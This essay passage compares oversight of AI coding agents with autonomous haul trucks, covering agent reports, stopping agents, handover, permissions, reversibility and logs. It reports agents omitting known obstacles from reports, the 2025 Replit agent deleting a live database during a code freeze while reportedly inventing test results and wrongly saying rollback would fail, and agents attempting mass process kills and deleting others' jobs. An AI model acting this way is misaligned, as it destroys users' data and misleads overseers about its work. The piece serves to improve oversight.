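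To prevent harm, the formula should use the time an agent can safely go unwatched. For an agent that can delete a database in one command, that time is zero, so the formula gives 0 + 1 = 1 agent. Even that assumes the person reads every command before it runs, which the approval figures make doubtful. The lesson about supervisors' limits therefore applies to agents at least as strongly as to bulldozers. A company can let one person run many agents if the agents' mistakes are easy to undo or if software blocks the serious ones.

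### An agent's report and the actual result

Someone who supervises several agents learns about their work mostly from their reports, and the latest models can be worse at reporting than older ones. OpenAI's safety report on its two new models, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), states that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example and says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

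An omission can be harder to catch than a false statement. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files, and the March file is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 and reports a total of £1.1 million. The arithmetic is right, and nothing in the report looks wrong. To find the gap, the manager has to compare the number of files the agent used with the 12 the task required.

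An agent's report has much the same weakness as the train's misleading confirmation at Yokohama, because the agent writes it from the same information, and with the same misunderstandings, that it used to do the work. Independent evidence has to come from somewhere else:

| The agent reports | How to check the result |
|---|---|
| All the tests pass | Run the original tests from a copy that the agent cannot edit |
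| It removed only duplicate records | Compare the number of records before and after, and look at a sample of those it removed |
| It emailed every customer on the list | Compare the list with the mail server's record of messages |
| It cannot restore the deleted data | Try restoring a backup to a separate copy |

Anthropic applied the same idea to auto mode. The model that reviews actions sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, and in Anthropic's tests the reviewer did worse when it could see the explanations and results. But the reviewer sometimes lacks information it needs. For example, if the agent tries to delete a job by its number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

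Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers using Copilot, a coding assistant, spent about a fifth of their time checking its suggestions. A program can do many of the checks in the table, including counting the monthly files. But before the work starts, a person or a program other than the agent has to decide what to check. Otherwise, the checks may cover only what the agent remembered to do.

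### What keeps running after someone presses stop

An AI agent can stop in ways that resemble a haul truck's exception mode. It may be waiting for a busy website or a locked file, and it will resume by itself when the wait ends. On the screen, it can look much like an agent that has finished. Someone who starts editing the files it is working on during the wait makes the same mistake as the workers who boarded two waiting trucks in 2019.

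A suspended agent would stay stopped until a person released it. This is harder to achieve with an agent than with a truck, because a truck is in one place and an agent's work may be spread over several systems:

| What can continue | Why it continues | What suspending the agent has to include |
|---|---|---|
| A queued job | Another system already has the instruction | Holding the queue and listing the agent's jobs in it |
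| A scheduled task | A timer starts a new copy of the agent | Switching off the timer |
| A helper agent | It runs separately, with its own instructions | Stopping every helper and blocking new ones |
| A login | The agent's account still works | Withdrawing the account's permission to change anything |

Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude, during a long session, tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised AI chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If the deletions had already reached a separate queue, stopping Claude alone might not have cancelled them.

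Helper agents are also difficult to supervise because a helper receives its task from the main agent in the same form as a user's request, so the task looks as if a person had authorised it. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, then reviews the helper's actions before the results come back. If someone suspends only the main agent, its helpers may keep following instructions that no one still endorses.

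When an agent in Claude Code has been refused too many times and no user is present, auto mode ends the agent's process. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't necessarily suspend all the agent's work. Withdrawing the permissions of the agent's account is probably the best first step, because it stops anything that uses the account, including helpers that nobody knew about. It won't stop a job that another system runs under its own account, so someone still has to check the job queues.

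Stopping suddenly can also do damage, as it did when trucks braked hard on wet roads. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new table by copying each batch and then deleting the originals. If it stops between the two steps, one batch will be in both tables, and those customers may get every letter twice. Databases can group the steps into a transaction, so that both take effect or neither does. A good stop function would either let a short transaction finish or cancel it cleanly. The person also needs an emergency stop for when the transaction itself is the problem.

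### Taking over from an agent

Before continuing an agent's work by hand, a person needs to know:

- which agents and helpers are still running, and which accounts they use
- what is queued or scheduled, and when it will start
- which action finished last, and whether another is half done
- what the agent has changed so far, and which changes nobody can undo
- what the user asked for, and what people have approved since
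- which parts of the agent's report someone has checked
- who else is using the same files or data

An agent can help the person who takes over its work by keeping notes as it goes. In a long session, a model eventually runs out of room for its earlier work, so tools have usually had it write a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details such as why an attempted fix failed, and says that GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes that it carries forward. Those details would help the person avoid repeating the failed fix. But the notes are still the agent's own account, and the person should compare them with a record of its actions.

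The system also has to register the change of control. In 2018, a worker recovering a haul truck drove it into another truck's path before the system had done so. Similarly, a person might start repairing a report while a helper agent is still writing to it, and the agent could then overwrite the repairs. The simplest protection is for the system to let only one person or agent change the report at a time, and to show everyone who that is.

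People may also lose the knowledge they need to take over. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 users worried about understanding their own code less well, and 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review. Mine and metro staff rarely practise driving by hand, but they can train for it with a fixed procedure. A programmer taking over from an agent may have to understand thousands of lines that no person has written or read. One remedy is to have people regularly do some of the work themselves in the parts of a system they might have to take over.

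### Replit, 2025: an agent deletes a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit, an online platform with its own AI coding agent, to build an app for a database of business contacts. He kept both the app and its database on Replit and had been working with the agent for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog's repost of a news article.

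Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that nothing should change. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July and adds that the agent had reportedly made up test results and data.

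The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work, but he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that it did. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data by hand, but his own post is probably the better evidence. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up on data he could have restored in minutes.

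The agent called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". News reports repeated these statements, but they are poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may have little to do with what led to the command. The accounts rely heavily on posts by Lemkin and by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, so it is unclear what the agent was trying to do when it deleted the data.

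The conditions that made the deletion possible are much clearer. Masad confirmed that an agent working in development, where programmers build and test, had deleted data from production, the live system. He called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The code freeze existed only as an instruction, like a work area at Jimblebar that somebody had announced over the radio but not locked in the software.

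Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback, and started building a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is the strongest of these changes, because it protects the live data even if the agent ignores its instructions. Early mines kept driverless and staffed trucks apart for a similar reason. But changes to an app are of little use until they reach the live system, and many agents, such as those that update orders or answer customers, have to work there all the time.

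### Permission lines in shared files

For an AI agent, the permission line could be a reservation on the files or records it is about to change, and the system would show that reservation to anyone who opens them.

Reservations are easier to enforce in software than on a haul road, because a database can reject a change from a person as easily as one from an agent. But an agent that held too many reservations would keep people from working. Each reservation should therefore cover little data and expire quickly. People should also be able to cancel a reservation, and cancelling it should make the agent stop and read the data again.

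Many systems avoid reservations by checking for conflicts only when a change is saved. Suppose an agent reads version 7 of a customer's record. While the agent is working, a clerk corrects the address, which creates version 8. The agent then tries to save its change on the condition that the record is still at version 7. The save fails, and the agent has to start again from the clerk's version. This protects the clerk's correction without anyone having to look at a display. It would not have helped Lemkin, because it deals with two changes to the same record, and his agent deleted the entire database.

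An equivalent safety bubble would keep agents away from whatever a person is working on. The records it needs to cover may be stored far apart, unlike the ground around a vehicle. If a clerk is correcting a supplier's bank details, the bubble should also cover payments due to that supplier, since an agent could otherwise send money to the old account. Someone has to identify these connections in advance and update them as the system changes, much as a mine's builder keeps the map up to date.

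It also matters how the bubble ends. If it lasted only while the clerk was logged in, it would end when the system logged them out over lunch, and an agent waiting to make the payments would go ahead with the details half corrected. The two trucks in 2019 drove off for much the same reason. A safer rule would keep the records closed to agents until the clerk finished or a colleague checked the work.

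Agents also need to know what belongs to whom. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared cluster of computers, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have been someone else's. The union's account of the Rio Tinto collision describes a similar mistake, in which controllers sent a command to the wrong train. The cluster could block an agent from deleting any job that the agent's user did not start.

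An agent's plan is the closest thing it has to a site awareness display, but the person who reads the plan is usually the one who assigned the task, and colleagues working in the same database may never see it. A separate page of agents' plans would probably fail those colleagues for the same reason that screens in the pit failed some drivers, who had to look away from their work to use them. A notice inside the record, such as "an agent will update this price at 3 pm", would reach the people it affects. The reservation system would have to generate the notice, because the agent's own description might not match what it could actually change.

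### How far can people undo the damage?

Companies can often undo an AI agent's mistake, for example by restoring a deleted file, but they can't undo a collision. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This difference is a strong reason to accept more mistakes from an agent than from a truck, and to let agents do much of their work without approval.

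But agents take many actions. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice, irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many agents would take none and some would take them routinely. The 0.8% estimate also comes from a model that judged each action separately, so it could miss a series of actions that are individually reversible but together cause damage nobody can undo.

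Rolling back a shared system can also destroy other people's work. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback discards all changes made after the chosen point, including the user's own edits. That is acceptable for one person's project, but if 50 staff had been taking orders for three hours before anyone noticed a deletion, restoring the earlier state would erase their orders. The company would need to restore only the missing data, which takes preparation and practice.

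Some work has no backup. The engineer Jack Vanlightly describes a case from a few days after the Replit incident, in which Google's Gemini command-line agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. Before giving an agent permission to delete anything, a company should restore a backup to check that it works. It could also have the system keep deleted data for a day before removing it, which would make many irreversible actions reversible at little cost.

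### Speed and records

Agents work too fast for anyone to watch each step, so live supervision is weaker than in a mine, where a controller sometimes has several seconds to stop a machine. But an agent can wait for a check without the physical risk of stopping a moving vehicle. A system can hold a deletion for a second while software reviews it, or overnight until a person does. Because this slows the work, it makes sense only for actions that could do serious harm.

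Agents can also leave fuller records than trucks do. An agent's log can contain every command it ran, every file it read and the text it wrote along the way, while the public record of a mine accident is often a few sentences. Investigators could use such a log to replay a failure many times with small changes, which nobody can do with a collision.

These logs are useful only if someone can put them together. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but it has no reliable way to link the separate requests that customers' own agents send to its models. The company deploying the agent is better placed to link them because it can record what happens in its own systems. It should give each agent its own account, because if an agent deletes a database while using an employee's login, the deletion will be logged under the employee's name.
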